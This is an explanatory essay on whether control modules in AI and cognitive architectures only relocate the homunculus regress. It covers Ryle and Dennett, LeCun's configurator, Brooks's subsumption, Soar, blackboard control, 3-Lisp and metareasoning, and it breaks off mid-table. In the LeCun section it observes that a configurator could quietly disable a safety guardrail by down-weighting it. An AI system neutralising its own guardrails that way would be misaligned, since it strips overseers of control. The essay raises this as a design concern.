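# Supervisory and executive modules in AI architectures, and whether they only move the problem

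## What a control module is, and when it leaves the problem unsolved

A control module is a part of a system whose job is to direct, select among, coordinate or check the other parts. Designers of AI systems add control modules because, when several components can each do something, something has to settle which of them acts, on what, and whether the result is good enough. An old objection in philosophy is that such a part may achieve nothing. If it needs the very ability it was supposed to supply, the designer has only moved the problem into the new part, which will then need a control module of its own. This objection defeats some control modules but does not apply to others.

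### The parts of a washing machine

A module is a part with its own inputs, outputs and job, which an engineer can change or remove separately. A washing machine's modules include an inlet valve, a heater, a drum motor and a drain pump. In older machines, a separate part called a cam timer controls when each of these runs. A small motor turns a stack of notched discs, and the notches open and close the switches of the valve, heater, drum motor and pump in a fixed order. The timer is an executive, a control module that decides what the system does next. An overflow switch that cuts off the water when the level gets too high is a monitor, a module that checks what another module is doing and can block it. Many machines also have a diverter that sends incoming water to the prewash, main-wash or softener compartment. The diverter is a router, a component that sends each input to one or a few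 of several processors.

The newer term "orchestrator" comes from agents built on language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text). It means the component that splits a task, assigns the pieces and decides when the work is done. The washing machine's timer does this in a rudimentary way. When someone selects "cottons, 60 degrees", the timer turns the choice into filling, heating, tumbling, rinsing and spinning, assigns each step to a part, and stops after the last. But engineers worked out those steps in advance, whereas an orchestrator has to work out the steps for tasks nobody foresaw, so the old objection that a control module only moves the problem begins to apply.

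### The regress objection

Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, gave the objection its classic form in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He argued against the view that an act is intelligent only if the agent first considered how to act. Considering is itself something that people do well or badly, so the agent would first have to consider how best to consider, and would never get started. Michael Dawson retells the argument in LibreTexts' *Architectures against Homunculi*, alongside a 1968 joke by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. In the joke, a theorist explains how people tie their shoes by saying that everyone has a little man inside the skull who takes the order and ties them. This doesn't explain how the little man ties them. Philosophers call the little man a homunculus, an inner agent assumed to have the whole ability that was to be explained.

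Applied to control modules, the argument runs as follows:

1. A system has some ability, such as choosing suitable actions.
2. It has the ability because a module inside it chooses suitable actions.
3. Choosing can go well or badly, and the module must do it well.
4. Whatever accounts for the system's choosing well must also account for the module's choosing well, so the module needs a chooser inside it too.
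5. Step 4 applies to that chooser, and to the next one, without end.
6. So nothing in the series ever accounts for choosing well.

Ryle concluded that step 2 is false as a general account of intelligence, since many intelligent acts involve no prior reflection. People who want to keep inner modules usually dispute step 4.

### When an infinite regress does harm

An endless series is not a defect in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* compares two series with the same structure. Every natural number has a successor, so there are infinitely many numbers, and few people mind. If every event had an earlier event as its cause, there would also be infinitely many events, which is open to objection because the evidence suggests that past time is finite.

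A regress is damaging when each member has the feature in question only by borrowing it from the next. In the encyclopedia's example, Anne needs a bag of sugar and borrows it from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi. If the chain ends, the sugar came from the last lender, who now has one bag fewer. If it never ends, Anne has a bag of sugar even though nobody has lost one. The homunculus regress is like the endless chain, because each inner chooser borrows its competence from the chooser inside it and the competence has no original source.

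Whether a regress is a problem also depends on the direction of dependence. From any object, one can form the set that contains only that object, then the set that contains only that set, and so on forever. Few people worry about this regress, because each set depends on the thing before it and the first object doesn't depend on any of the sets. Similarly, a washing machine that logged every cycle, then logged that it had made a log entry, and so on, would run out of memory, but it would still have cleaned the clothes because washing them doesn't depend on the log.

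Whether a regress is vicious also depends on what one wants to explain. The philosopher Ricki Bliss, whose work the encyclopedia discusses, distinguishes between asking why a particular member has a feature and asking why anything has it at all. An endless chain can answer the first question for every member without answering the second. For example, "the timer closed the motor switch" explains why a drum started turning, but "a part of it chooses well" doesn't explain how any machine could choose well.

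Every real machine has a finite number of controllers, so the chain always stops somewhere. The practical worry is that it stops too early, at a module whose success nobody can explain. The designer has then only moved the problem into a new module, a training signal or a specification, where it is as large as before.

### The standard reply

Step 4 fails if the inner module does less than the whole system does. The psychologist Fred Attneave made this point at the start of the 1960s in "In Defense of Homunculi". An inner agent leads to a regress only if it has to do everything. If some of the work happens outside it, the agent has less to do, and any agent inside it has less still. Fodor argued similarly in his shoelace paper that psychologists make progress by "replacing global little men by less global little men". Daniel Dennett wrote in *Brainstorms* (1978) that homunculi are a danger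 "only if they duplicate entire the talents they are rung in to explain". William Lycan, in *Consciousness* (1987), compared the mind to a large company with departments inside departments, where a single worker on one level's chart is a whole office on the level below.

Dennett calls getting rid of an inner agent in this way "discharging" it. For example, suppose a shopping program has a part that picks the cheapest of 500 offers.

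- To pick the cheapest, store the first price, take the next one, replace the stored price if the new one is lower, and repeat until the list ends.
- To find out whether one price is lower, write both in binary with the same number of digits and compare them from the left. At the first place where they differ, the price with the 0 is lower.
- To find out whether two digits differ, use a circuit whose output is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on.

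Each step here is easier than the one before, and the last requires only a yes or a no, which a few transistors can give. Dennett describes this as getting rid of the clever inner agent by "organizing armies of such idiots to do the work". Dawson raises the worry that explaining one step by four more seems to leave four things to explain, but that would be a fair complaint only if each of the four were as hard as the original.

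Computer scientists call the bottom layer of such a breakdown the architecture. Dawson says it must contain basic operations, the objects they apply to, and a control scheme that determines which operation comes next. The control scheme is itself an executive, in the layer that was supposed to have none, but in an ordinary processor it works mechanically. A counter holds the address of an instruction. Circuits fetch that instruction, its pattern of bits switches on the circuit for one operation, and the counter goes up by one (or takes a new value, if the instruction is a jump). No part of this loop judges which instruction would be suitable. The wiring behaves as the rule for adding one describes, so the processor doesn't need a rule-reader to look up the rule and follow it. The breakdown ends there because physics explains why the wiring behaves that way, and the same loop could be built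 from hydraulic valves instead of transistors. Dawson adds that the physical account need not be given, as long as it is available.

The reply shows that inner agents *can* be harmless, and leaves open whether any particular one is. In a passage from *Brainstorms* that he reprinted for Edge's *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?* (2008), Dennett described how an AI programmer begins, with a flow chart of evaluators, rememberers, discriminators and overseers, and he called these "homunculi with a vengeance". They are respectable only as a loan that the programmer intends to pay back. (Dennett also wrote there that he had since changed his mind about how to handle the temptation to put a boss in the brain, so the reply above is his view of 1978.)

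### Who reads the zeros and ones?

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle raised what is probably the deepest objection. Discharge relies on a bottom level where very stupid agents handle zeros and ones. But physics has only voltages, not zeros and ones, and a voltage counts as a one because somebody treats it as a one. Without that person, no symbols are handled at the bottom, so there is no computation to make up the upper levels. On this view, the decomposition only moved the intelligent agent outside the machine, as the person who interprets it.

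The circuits work the same way under any interpretation or none. When exactly one input voltage is high, the output voltage goes high and opens or closes the next switch, and the same offer ends up in the store whether or not anyone is there to call it the cheapest. This is a good answer to questions about control, but it doesn't settle questions about meaning, because whether anything in the machine is *about* prices may well depend on the people who built it and use it. Someone who hoped that discharge would explain understanding should therefore take Searle seriously, though someone who wanted to know how the machine selects one output over another loses little by conceding the point.

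Max Bennett and Peter Hacker made a related complaint about vocabulary in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003). They argued that only a whole person or animal decides or interprets, so it is confused to say that a part of one does. Dennett answered that he credits the parts with only a weaker version of these powers. This is easy to accept for machines, where "the timer decides" means that the timer's output determines what happens next.

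### Three regresses

Discharge addresses a regress in explanation, but control modules face other regresses too. This report distinguishes three kinds of regress, using its own division rather than an established one.

- The explanatory regress: explaining an ability by a part that has the same ability. Fodor's little man is the pure case.
- The decision regress: needing to decide how to decide, and how to decide that, before acting. Ryle's hero is stuck in this one as well.
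- The trust regress: needing a checker for every checker.

A designer can solve one of these and still have the others. Suppose a program must calculate whether each calculation is worth the time before running it, and the same rule applies to that preliminary calculation. Every step is mechanical, so there is no homunculus, but the program never acts because each calculation has to wait for another. The reverse happens when a chess player with five seconds left plays the first move that occurs to her. This ends the deliberation but doesn't explain why the moves that occur to her tend to be good.

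It is possible to explain how a system works without having good reason to trust it, and the reverse is also possible. A technician can explain an overflow switch completely, from the float to the contact, and it may still stick when the valve fails. A customs service can test a sniffer dog on thousands of suitcases and have excellent grounds for relying on it, while only partly understanding how the dog tells one smell from another.

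### Four questions for any control module

The following questions are a way of finding out which regress, if any, a given module leaves open.

1. Is the module's job smaller than the system's? If the part has to do everything that the whole was supposed to do, discharge has not begun.
2. Is its procedure specified? A specification can be a list of steps, or a network together with the signal that trains it. A label such as "planner" is neither.
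3. What ends the chain of control? The stopping point could be a fixed rule, a learned response, a proof, a budget or a human judgment.
4. What difficulty remains, and where does it sit?

The cam timer passes easily. It only switches things on and off, the notches specify when, and the chain ends in a fixed rule. The engineers who cut the discs still had to design a good washing programme, but they could do that once, at leisure, for a handful of fabrics. Most AI designers are trying to build something for which nobody can design the programme in advance.

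### LeCun's configurator

Yann LeCun's design for an autonomous agent is a harder case. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed six modules in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). Perception estimates the state of the world. A world model predicts the results of actions the agent is considering. A cost module scores the predicted states with a single number, roughly the agent's discomfort, and an actor searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost. A short-term memory keeps track of states and costs. The sixth module, the configurator, sets up the others for the task at hand. LeCun describes its role as executive control and speculates that it may correspond to structures in the prefrontal cortex.

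He gives two reasons for having one. The same circuits can serve many tasks, and knowledge the agent gains in one task carries over to the next, because the agent adjusts a single world model instead of using a separate one for each skill. The drawback is that the agent can do only one task at a time.

The configurator's job is smaller than the agent's, since it does not perceive, predict or work out movements. However, LeCun writes that perhaps its most important function is to set subgoals, and breaking an unfamiliar task into subgoals is a large part of planning. The module may be as capable of that part of planning as the system it was meant to help explain.

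On the second question, LeCun is fairly concrete about how the configurator would act on the other modules. Where these are transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models), it could feed them extra input tokens that change how they process the rest of their input. It could change weights in the lower layers of a vision network to make it detect simple shapes. It could alter the cost by changing the weights in a sum of simpler costs. He is less concrete about how the configurator would choose these settings. On how it could learn to decompose a complex task, he writes, "I shall leave this question open for future investigation", and in his list of limitations he calls the configurator the "most mysterious" of the poorly understood parts. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), published four months earlier, had already listed how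 to construct and train the configurator among the things still to be defined.

The design itself offers a partial solution. Meta AI's post describes planning on two levels, where the upper level searches for a sequence of abstract actions that minimises predicted cost. These abstract actions are subgoals for the lower level to meet, such as having the ingredients of a crêpe properly mixed. If search could produce subgoals this way in general, the configurator would have much less to do. But the search needs a world model that has learned the right abstractions, so much of the difficulty would move into training. LeCun calls hierarchical planning "a largely unsolved problem".

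The design has no second configurator above the first. The task comes from outside, and the chain ends at what LeCun calls the intrinsic cost, which is hard-wired and cannot be changed by training. He would put basic drives and safety guardrails there. The chain does not end cleanly, though, because he also allows the configurator to modulate the intrinsic cost. He recommends keeping this modulation simple, since a complex one might make the drives and guardrails hard to control. The concern seems right, because a configurator could disable a guardrail without altering it, by setting its weight close to zero. So even a full account of how the configurator picks subgoals would leave open whether it can be trusted with the guardrails.

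The configurator can be described as an inner agent whose work has not yet been explained by simpler mechanisms, and LeCun is open about that. It does not create a vicious regress, because nothing in the design implies that it needs a configurator of its own. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (Roynard, 2026) cites a critical review that found the configurator underspecified.

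Since 2022, much of the development work has gone into the world model. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) cites V-JEPA 2 and DINO-WM, two systems that learn to predict in an abstract representation of video or images and then plan with the predictions. In V-JEPA 2's robot trials on picking up and placing objects, the researchers did the configurator's job themselves by supplying pictures of the intermediate goals and fixing in advance how long the planner should pursue each one. More recent work does address subgoals. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) cites SAGE, a planner that generates actions conditioned on a subgoal. This is useful, but such a planner still needs a source of good subgoals.

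A robot planner from 2024 has a fully specified configurator. In *Closed-loop Multi-step Planning* (2024), a robot drives by running one small controller at a time, for going straight, turning left or turning right. When going straight would end in a collision, a module named the Configurator simulates the alternatives (left then straight, right then straight), stores the outcomes as a graph, searches the graph for a safe path and queues the controllers for that path. The follow-up, *Closed-loop multi-step planning with innate physics knowledge* (2024), formally defines the module as a tuple (𝒢, D_G, Ψ, R), where 𝒢 is the map of states and transitions, D_G is the overall goal, Ψ is a guard on each transition, and R feeds the goal or an obstacle into each simulated state. However, the Configurator's job is very small, and people supplied the manoeuvres and the knowledge of physics beforehand.

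*ToolSelf* (2026) has a much wider range, covering any task that one can describe in words. It prompts a language model to produce the next configuration for an agent working on a complex task: a subgoal, a strategy, a set of tools, relevant knowledge and a way of managing context. This is close to the job that LeCun left open. However, the procedure begins with the instruction to "Mentally plan the overall task execution", which names the ability to plan without breaking it down into simpler steps. Whatever skill the agent has at splitting up tasks comes from the language model's training, so the problem has moved there.

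## Choosing the next step by competition, fixed priority and impasse

LeCun's configurator would have to work out which subgoal suits a task, and nobody has yet specified how. Several older architectures avoid this problem by using a fixed procedure to choose the next step, so no part of them has to work out what should happen next. For example, one wire overrides another, or the first option to reach a threshold goes ahead. Other designs use a fixed procedure for the easy cases and, when it can't decide, treat the choice as another problem for the system to solve. In each case, we can identify what ends the chain of control and what the designer had to supply by hand to make it end well.

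### Wires that override other wires

Most mobile robots of the early 1980s passed information along a chain, from sensing to map-building, planning, execution and motor control. Every link had to exist before the robot could do anything. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, stacked complete behaviours on top of each other instead, in what he called a subsumption architecture. Each layer consists of small modules that send messages along wires, with no shared memory. Two kinds of wire let one module override another:

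- An inhibiting wire ends at a module's output. A signal on it blocks the module's messages for a preset time.
- A suppressing wire ends at a module's input. A signal on it blocks the usual messages for a preset time and takes their place.

Brooks built the layers from the bottom up and left each one running when he added the next.

- **Level 0 avoids contact.** A module named Feelforce treats every obstacle on the sonar map as pushing the robot away, with a force that falls with the square of the distance, and adds up the pushes. If the total is large, Runaway sends a command to turn and move off. Separately, Collide halts the robot when something is dead ahead.
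- **Level 1 wanders.** Wander produces a new heading every ten seconds or so. Avoid combines this heading with the total push from the obstacles, and the resulting command suppresses Runaway's.
- **Level 2 explores.** When the robot has been idle for a few seconds, Whenlook inhibits wandering and starts a search for a corridor of free space. Pathplan then sends headings towards the end of the corridor, which suppress Wander's headings on their way into Avoid.

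If someone steps in front of the robot while it is following a corridor, Pathplan keeps steering toward the same place. Avoid adds a push away from the person to Pathplan's heading, and the robot detours. No part of the robot compares the value of exploring with the value of not hitting people. Brooks concluded that a mobile robot has "no need for a central control module".

The robot spent a few hours wandering around a laboratory and a machine room. Brooks reports no collisions, though he adds that the moving obstacles deliberately moved slowly. The robot sometimes got stuck when a sonar error put the goal behind a wall, because the pull of the goal and the push of the wall could almost cancel out. Avoid ignores trivial movements, so it sent no command and the robot stood still. Whenlook then detected that the robot was idle and started a new search. Whenlook monitors only a busy signal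 and a clock. It therefore needs no information about walls or goals, but it also can't tell whether the next corridor will lead to the same wall.

The chain of control ends in wiring that Brooks designed by hand. He had to decide which wires override which others, for how long, and how large a force must be before a module responds to it. This works if he foresaw the conflicts. He wrote that the importance of a goal can depend on the context, and that a robot inspecting railway track should stop when it hears a train. A designer could handle this case by adding a train detector with a suppressing wire, but would first have to anticipate it.

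The experiment also tested only the lower levels of the design. Brooks listed eight levels of competence, up to reasoning about how objects behave. He had finished levels 0 and 1 and started on level 2, using a sonar-based corridor finder in place of an unfinished vision module. His results are good evidence that a robot can wander and avoid obstacles without an executive, but they provide little evidence about whether it could also plan without one.

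### A race between a carrot and a packet of crisps

With fixed wiring, a higher layer overrides a lower one whenever it sends a signal, even when the evidence for doing so is weak. In a race between possible actions, the outcome depends on the strength of the evidence for each. *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change* (Verbruggen, McLaren and Chambers, 2014) uses the example of a person who sees a carrot and some crisps. Each possible action has an accumulator, a counter that rises as evidence for the action comes in. The person takes the action whose accumulator reaches its threshold first.

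In the simplest version, each counter rises at a steady rate. If it starts at *a* and rises by *v* per second, it reaches a threshold of *b* after (*b* − *a*) / *v* seconds. Suppose the counter for the crisps rises by 200 points a second and the counter for the carrot by 160, and both start at zero with a threshold of 100. The first row of the table shows this race, and the other rows change one or two of the numbers.

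| Setting | Crisps finish | Carrot finishes | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both start at 0, threshold 100 | 500 ms | 625 ms | Crisps |
| Carrot starts at 30 | 500 ms | 438 ms | Carrot |
| Carrot starts at 30, crisps rise by 240 | 417 ms | 438 ms | Crisps |
| Carrot starts at 30, both thresholds 200 | 1,000 ms | 1,063 ms | Crisps |

A resolution to eat better could give the carrot its head start of 30. In the third row, the crisps overcome it because their evidence comes in faster, perhaps because the packet is open. The last row is less intuitive, because a higher threshold means more caution but favours the crisps. The head start matters less when more evidence is needed. With these rates, the carrot wins only if the threshold is below 150.

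Stopping an action can work in the same way, as a race between starting the movement and stopping it. Suppose a person's movement will start after 500 ms, and stopping takes 250 ms from the stop signal. A signal at 200 ms comes in time, since stopping finishes at 450 ms, but a signal at 300 ms comes too late. This calculation assumes that neither process affects the other. Verbruggen (2016), in *Executive Control of Actions Across Time and Space*, reports that his group found strong dependence between the two when they varied task difficulty, so the independent race is at best an approximation. He takes the result as evidence that control comes from competition, with no separate system overseeing it.

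A race between options ends when one crosses a threshold, which requires no judgement. The remaining difficulty is explaining the rates and thresholds. Researchers usually estimate them by fitting the model to people's reaction times and errors. A good fit describes how an option won, but it doesn't explain why that option had an advantage.

Verbruggen and colleagues suggest that feedback is part of the answer, because an action that turns out better than expected gains value and so has an advantage in later races. Learning can also supply the rules that bias a race, as it does in networks with trained gates. But Verbruggen and colleagues still list how people select the rules and goals in the first place as an open question. The answer is much less obvious when nobody gives an instruction than when, for example, a parent does.

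### Norman and Shallice's supervisor

The psychologists Donald Norman and Tim Shallice proposed a two-part scheme in *Attention to Action*, which they circulated in 1980 and published in 1986. The first part, contention scheduling, is a competition between schemas, which are learned programs for routine actions such as filling a kettle. Sights, sounds and active schemas raise a schema's activation, while schemas that need the same hand or tool inhibit each other. A schema whose activation passes its threshold runs until it reaches its goal or something else shuts it off.

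This explains why someone who means to stop at a shop on the way home can drive straight past it. Every junction triggers the schema for driving home. Norman and Shallice thought that avoiding such mistakes required a second part, the Supervisory Attentional System. It handles planning, troubleshooting, unfamiliar sequences, dangerous or difficult actions, and cases where a person has to resist a strong habit or temptation. The supervisor influences action only by adding activation to some schemas and inhibiting others, and contention scheduling still selects which one runs.

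Evidence from brain damage fits this division. Some patients with frontal lobe damage will pick up a jug and pour a drink simply because the jug and a glass are in front of them. This is roughly what one would expect if the competition still worked without the supervisor.

Critics saw a homunculus in the supervisor because it has to recognise that a situation is new, come up with a plan, remember the plan and detect when it's failing. These abilities most need explaining, but Norman and Shallice explained how the supervisor performs them in far less detail than how schemas compete. Alan Baddeley, who adopted the supervisor as a model for the "central executive" in his theory of working memory, accepted that his executive was something of a homunculus. He defended it as a way to mark out work still to be done, and in *Exploring the Central Executive* (1996) he began splitting it into separate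 abilities, such as coordinating two tasks and switching between strategies.

Shallice did the same with his own supervisor. In a 1996 paper, he and Paul Burgess divided it into processes such as generating a new schema, holding it in working memory, monitoring how well it works and rejecting it if it fails. With Donald Stuss and others, he also linked different regions of the frontal lobes to task-setting, monitoring and energising responses. Stephen Monsell and Jon Driver gave this programme a slogan in 2000: "Dissolve, deconstruct, or fractionate, the executive! Let a hundred idiots flourish!"

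Dividing an executive into more parts does not necessarily make the parts simpler, however. Verbruggen and colleagues complain that many researchers have replaced one homunculus with several, given names such as "inhibition" or "updating", without explaining how any of them works. This seems a fair criticism of a bare list of functions, since discharging a homunculus requires specifying procedures as well as naming functions.

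Psychologists have proposed a procedure for monitoring, at least. In the conflict-monitoring account, a brain region computes how strongly incompatible responses are active at the same time. A simple version multiplies the two activations. If "press left" is at 0.9 and "press right" is at 0.8, conflict is 0.72, but if "press right" is only at 0.1, conflict is 0.09. High conflict strengthens the task-relevant pathways on later trials. No part of this monitor has to understand the task, but something must already have determined which pathways are relevant.

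Making a plan for an unfamiliar situation is much harder to break down into simpler processes. In 2000, Richard Cooper and Shallice published a working simulation of contention scheduling in which a program makes coffee, but they wrote the schemas and their triggers by hand. A routine action is selected when its schema crosses a threshold, but selecting a novel one still depends on a supervisor that researchers have only partly explained.

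### Soar turns a stuck choice into a subgoal

Soar, an architecture for AI agents that dates from the early 1980s, has no separate supervisor for hard cases. Its decision procedure, described in *Soar* (Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1987), contains no knowledge of any task. When the procedure can't reach a decision, the same system works on that decision.

Soar's basic unit of choice is the operator, which can be a physical action or a step of reasoning. In the current version, according to Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, each cycle runs as follows:

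1. New input arrives in working memory.
2. All the rules that match the situation fire in parallel. Some propose operators and others add preferences, such as "A is better than B", "C is as bad as possible" or "reject D".
3. When no more rules fire, the fixed procedure reads the preferences and selects an operator.
4. Further rules apply the operator, and any resulting commands go out to the motors or other modules.

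Step 3 fails if the preferences are missing or contradict each other. Soar then reaches an impasse, and the kind of impasse indicates what is lacking. If no rule proposed an operator, the agent needs new options. If several operators tie or conflict, it needs a reason to prefer one. If the same operator stays selected from cycle to cycle, the agent probably either doesn't know how to carry it out or is waiting for an action in the world to finish. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) calls these "typed" impasses, and the type is useful because it gives the agent a specific problem to solve.

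The eight-puzzle, for example, has eight numbered tiles and one gap on a three-by-three board. Suppose three tiles can slide into the gap and no rule determines which move is best.

1. The three moves tie, and Soar creates a substate, a separate workspace whose goal is to break the tie.
2. In the substate, the agent evaluates each move in turn. (The official Soar tutorial uses one evaluation operator for each tied option.) The agent imagines making the move and counts how many tiles would then be in their final places. Say that the answers are five for left, four for right and four for down.
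3. Rules turn these counts into preferences for left over the others.
4. The preferences go back to the original state, the decision procedure selects left, and Soar deletes the substate.
5. A mechanism named chunking traces which facts about the original state the result depended on. It stores a new rule with those facts as its conditions and the preferences as its action.

The next time the same facts hold, the rule fires at once and there is no impasse. Chunking thus turns slow deliberation into a fast response. But Laird notes that it requires decisions in the substate to be deterministic, so Soar does not use it when numeric preferences determined the choice.

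The substate runs the same decision cycle as the state above it, so it can also reach an impasse and get a substate of its own. Laird and colleagues say that Soar can reflect on its own problem-solving "to arbitrary levels", and *NL2GenSym* (2025) notes that the nesting can in theory go on forever. This is a real decision regress if the agent lacks the relevant knowledge. With no rules, Soar has nothing to propose in its first state or in any substate, so it keeps creating substates until it reaches a limit in the software.

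The chain normally ends when a rule applies without further thought. The 1987 version came with 52 default rules for tasks such as backing out of dead ends and looking ahead to compare tied operators. Laird adds that an agent can keep track of time in a substate and settle for a poor or even random choice if time is running out. Changes in the world can also end an impasse. If a robot is deciding which of several blocks to pick up and someone takes away all but one, only one proposal is left and the substate disappears.

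Soar's designers therefore avoided a homunculus, but the people who write Soar agents have to supply a good deal by hand. In the eight-puzzle, somebody had to write the moves, the rules for imagining their results and the idea of counting tiles. The larger demonstrations have the same limitation. Laird and colleagues rebuilt about a quarter of R1, an industrial program that configured computers, by giving Soar the same knowledge as the existing system. This shows that the architecture can organise expert knowledge and improve with practice, but not that it could have acquired the knowledge unaided.

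Recent projects try to get that knowledge from language models. *NL2GenSym* uses them to write Soar rules from descriptions in ordinary language. *CogRec* (2025), a system that recommends products, sends its impasses to a language model and uses chunking to store the answer as a permanent rule. An impasse is a sensible time to consult a language model, since it occurs when the system's own rules are insufficient. However, the language model now handles the hard part of the choice, and a bad answer may become a permanent rule. In 1987, Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom listed recovery from errors in learning among the things that Soar could not do.

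### A second blackboard for control

In *A Blackboard Architecture for Control* (1985), Barbara Hayes-Roth proposed another way of making control an ordinary problem. In a blackboard system, specialist programs watch a shared store of partial results, the blackboard. When a specialist finds something it can work on, it adds a possible action to a list. The list usually holds many actions, so the system needs a way to pick the next one.

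Earlier systems mostly left the choice of the next step to a scheduler with the strategy built into its code. Hayes-Roth added a second blackboard for control, where control specialists post decisions about strategy, such as what to concentrate on and which kinds of action to favour, and can revise them while the system is running. The actions they propose go on the same list as those from the other specialists, and a simple scheduler scores each action against the decisions currently on the control blackboard.

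Her main example was a program that plans a series of errands. A toy version shows how the scoring could work. Suppose the current strategy uses a weight of 3 for importance and 2 for closeness to the station. The pharmacy scores 0.9 for importance and 0.2 for closeness, for a total of 3.1. The post office scores 0.5 and 1.0, for a total of 3.5, so the program works on the post office next. If a control specialist then halves the weight on closeness because the shops are about to shut, the totals become 2.9 and 2.5, and the pharmacy goes first.

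The control blackboard doesn't need a third blackboard to decide which control action to take, because the scheduler treats "change the weights" like any other action on the list. The chain of controllers ends in a loop that updates the list, picks the action with the best score and runs it. This loop is as mechanical as Soar's decision procedure, but the quality of its choices depends on control specialists, scoring rules and initial weights that people wrote. If no specialist proposes changing the weights, the system will keep applying them even when they no longer suit the situation.

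### An endless tower on a finite machine

The regress appears most literally in a programming language. An interpreter is a program that runs other programs, and programmers can write a Lisp interpreter in Lisp itself. That interpreter needs something to run it, which could be another copy, and so on. Brian Cantwell Smith made this infinite tower of interpreters part of the definition of 3-Lisp, a language he presented in his 1982 doctoral thesis at MIT.

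The tower lets a program inspect and change how the machine is running it. Suppose a program is averaging 10,000 temperature readings and finds that one is missing. An ordinary procedure could only return some value to the calculation. In 3-Lisp, the programmer can write a reflective procedure, which runs one level up, as if it were part of the interpreter. It receives the expression the program was working on, the current values of the variables and a representation of what was due to happen next. It can then skip the reading, restart the calculation or abandon it. A reflective procedure can also call another one, which runs a further level up.

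3-Lisp is defined as an infinite tower of interpreters, but a computer can run it with finitely many. Jim des Rivières and Smith explained why in *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages* (1984). Above a certain level, every interpreter is only running the standard interpreter below it, so its state is entirely predictable and the implementation leaves it out. When a program calls a reflective procedure, the implementation constructs the state the next level would have had and continues from there. It drops back down when nothing unusual is happening at that level any more. A program that reflects three levels deep needs about three levels, and its results are the same as if the whole tower had been running.

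In 3-Lisp, every level depends on the one above to run it, but the chain isn't endless in practice because an ordinary program in another language runs whichever level is active. Smith and his colleagues had to write this program by hand, along with the standard interpreter that defines each level. 3-Lisp has no means of judging when to reflect or what to change, so they did not have to supply one. A programmer who wants a sensible response to a missing temperature still has to write it.

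### An agent without a central loop

Some recent designs return to Brooks's idea with language models in place of his small modules. *A Concurrent Modular Agent* (Maruyama, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework in which many modules run at the same time and no central loop schedules them. The modules exchange text messages and share a searchable database of memories. ALTER3, a humanoid robot built on this framework, has about 20 modules. One describes the camera image, one predicts what may happen next, and three with different personalities talk among themselves so that the robot doesn't only react to its surroundings.

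Several modules use a language model to determine whether they should be active. Each module's prompt contains its own instructions, the robot's recent memories and a question about whether its function is needed right now. Another module writes reports on the state of the whole system, and a separate module uses those reports to rewrite the instructions of key modules. The system therefore has no central scheduler, but the reports influence much of it.

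Maruyama and colleagues cite subsumption as an inspiration for the way modules send each other messages. The resemblance is limited, because Brooks's wires block a signal without assessing its relevance, while ALTER3's modules use a general-purpose language model to judge what the situation calls for. Each question is small, but the most capable component in the system answers it. The decisions ultimately depend on the model's learned responses to prompts, and the designers supplied those prompts, divided the system into modules and set the routes for messages.

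To test the system, the researchers put ALTER3 in a public space at the 2025 Venice Architecture Biennale and let visitors talk to it. They recorded about 14 hours of activity and present a plot of when each module produced output, along with samples of the robot's text. The plot shows that the modules kept producing output without a central scheduler, and that some switched on and off. In one sample, the robot's autobiography includes a suggestion about juggling flaming torches from one of the three conversing modules, so material passed between modules through the shared memory.

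The researchers also claim that the system is robust and stays coherent over long periods, and that the robot shows emerging personality traits. The evidence for these claims is much weaker. They did not compare ALTER3 with a version that has a central loop, remove modules to see what changed, or score the robot on any task. They say one module can fail without directly affecting the others, but they report no trial in which they made one fail. The sample texts read as if one character wrote them, but a single language model with the same memories in its prompt might well have written something similar.

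## Deciding how much to deliberate

An agent that thinks before it acts has to decide when to stop thinking. A Soar agent can keep track of time and settle for a poor choice when time is short, but a fixed time limit wastes effort on easy problems and cuts hard ones off too early. A more ambitious design adds a control module that chooses which computation to run next and when to stop and act. Researchers call this metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning. Comparing computations is also a computation, so the module's own work raises the same question of what to compute and when to stop, which starts the decision regress.

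In 1967, the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that the standard theory of rational choice requires someone betting on a remote digit of π to work out the digit, even if the work costs more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without paradox. Lipman (1991) quotes the passage at the start of *How to Decide How to Decide How to...*.

### The value of one more computation

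Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave what became the standard formula in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). The value of a computation is the expected utility of acting after it, minus the expected utility of acting now, minus the cost of the computation:

VOC(*c*) = E[utility of the best action after *c*] − utility of the best action now − cost(*c*)

Suppose action A is worth 10, and action B is worth either 4 or 14 with equal chance. B is worth 9 on average, so an agent that acts now takes A and gets 10. Suppose the agent can first work out what B is worth, but doing so lowers its result by 0.5. It then takes B if B is worth 14 and A if B is worth 4. Before subtracting the 0.5, its expected result rises from 10 to (14 + 10) / 2 = 12, so the computation is worth 12 − 10 − 0.5 = 1.5.

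The computation has value only because it might change the decision. If B were worth either 4 or 8, the agent would choose A whatever it learned, and would lose 0.5 by doing the computation.

A module could use the formula in a loop. It calculates the value of each available computation, runs the one with the highest value, updates its estimates and starts again. When no computation has a positive value, it stops and takes the action that looks best.

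### Charging for the calculation

The loop leaves out the computation needed to calculate the values. Suppose the agent meets two kinds of problem equally often. In one kind, B is worth 4 or 14, and in the other it is worth 4 or 8. The agent can't tell which kind it has met unless it calculates the value of investigating B, which itself takes computation.

| Policy | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Take A at once | 10 |
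| Always investigate B | 10.5 |
| Calculate whether to investigate B, at a price of 0.1 | 10.65 |
| Calculate whether to investigate B, at a price of 0.3 | 10.45 |

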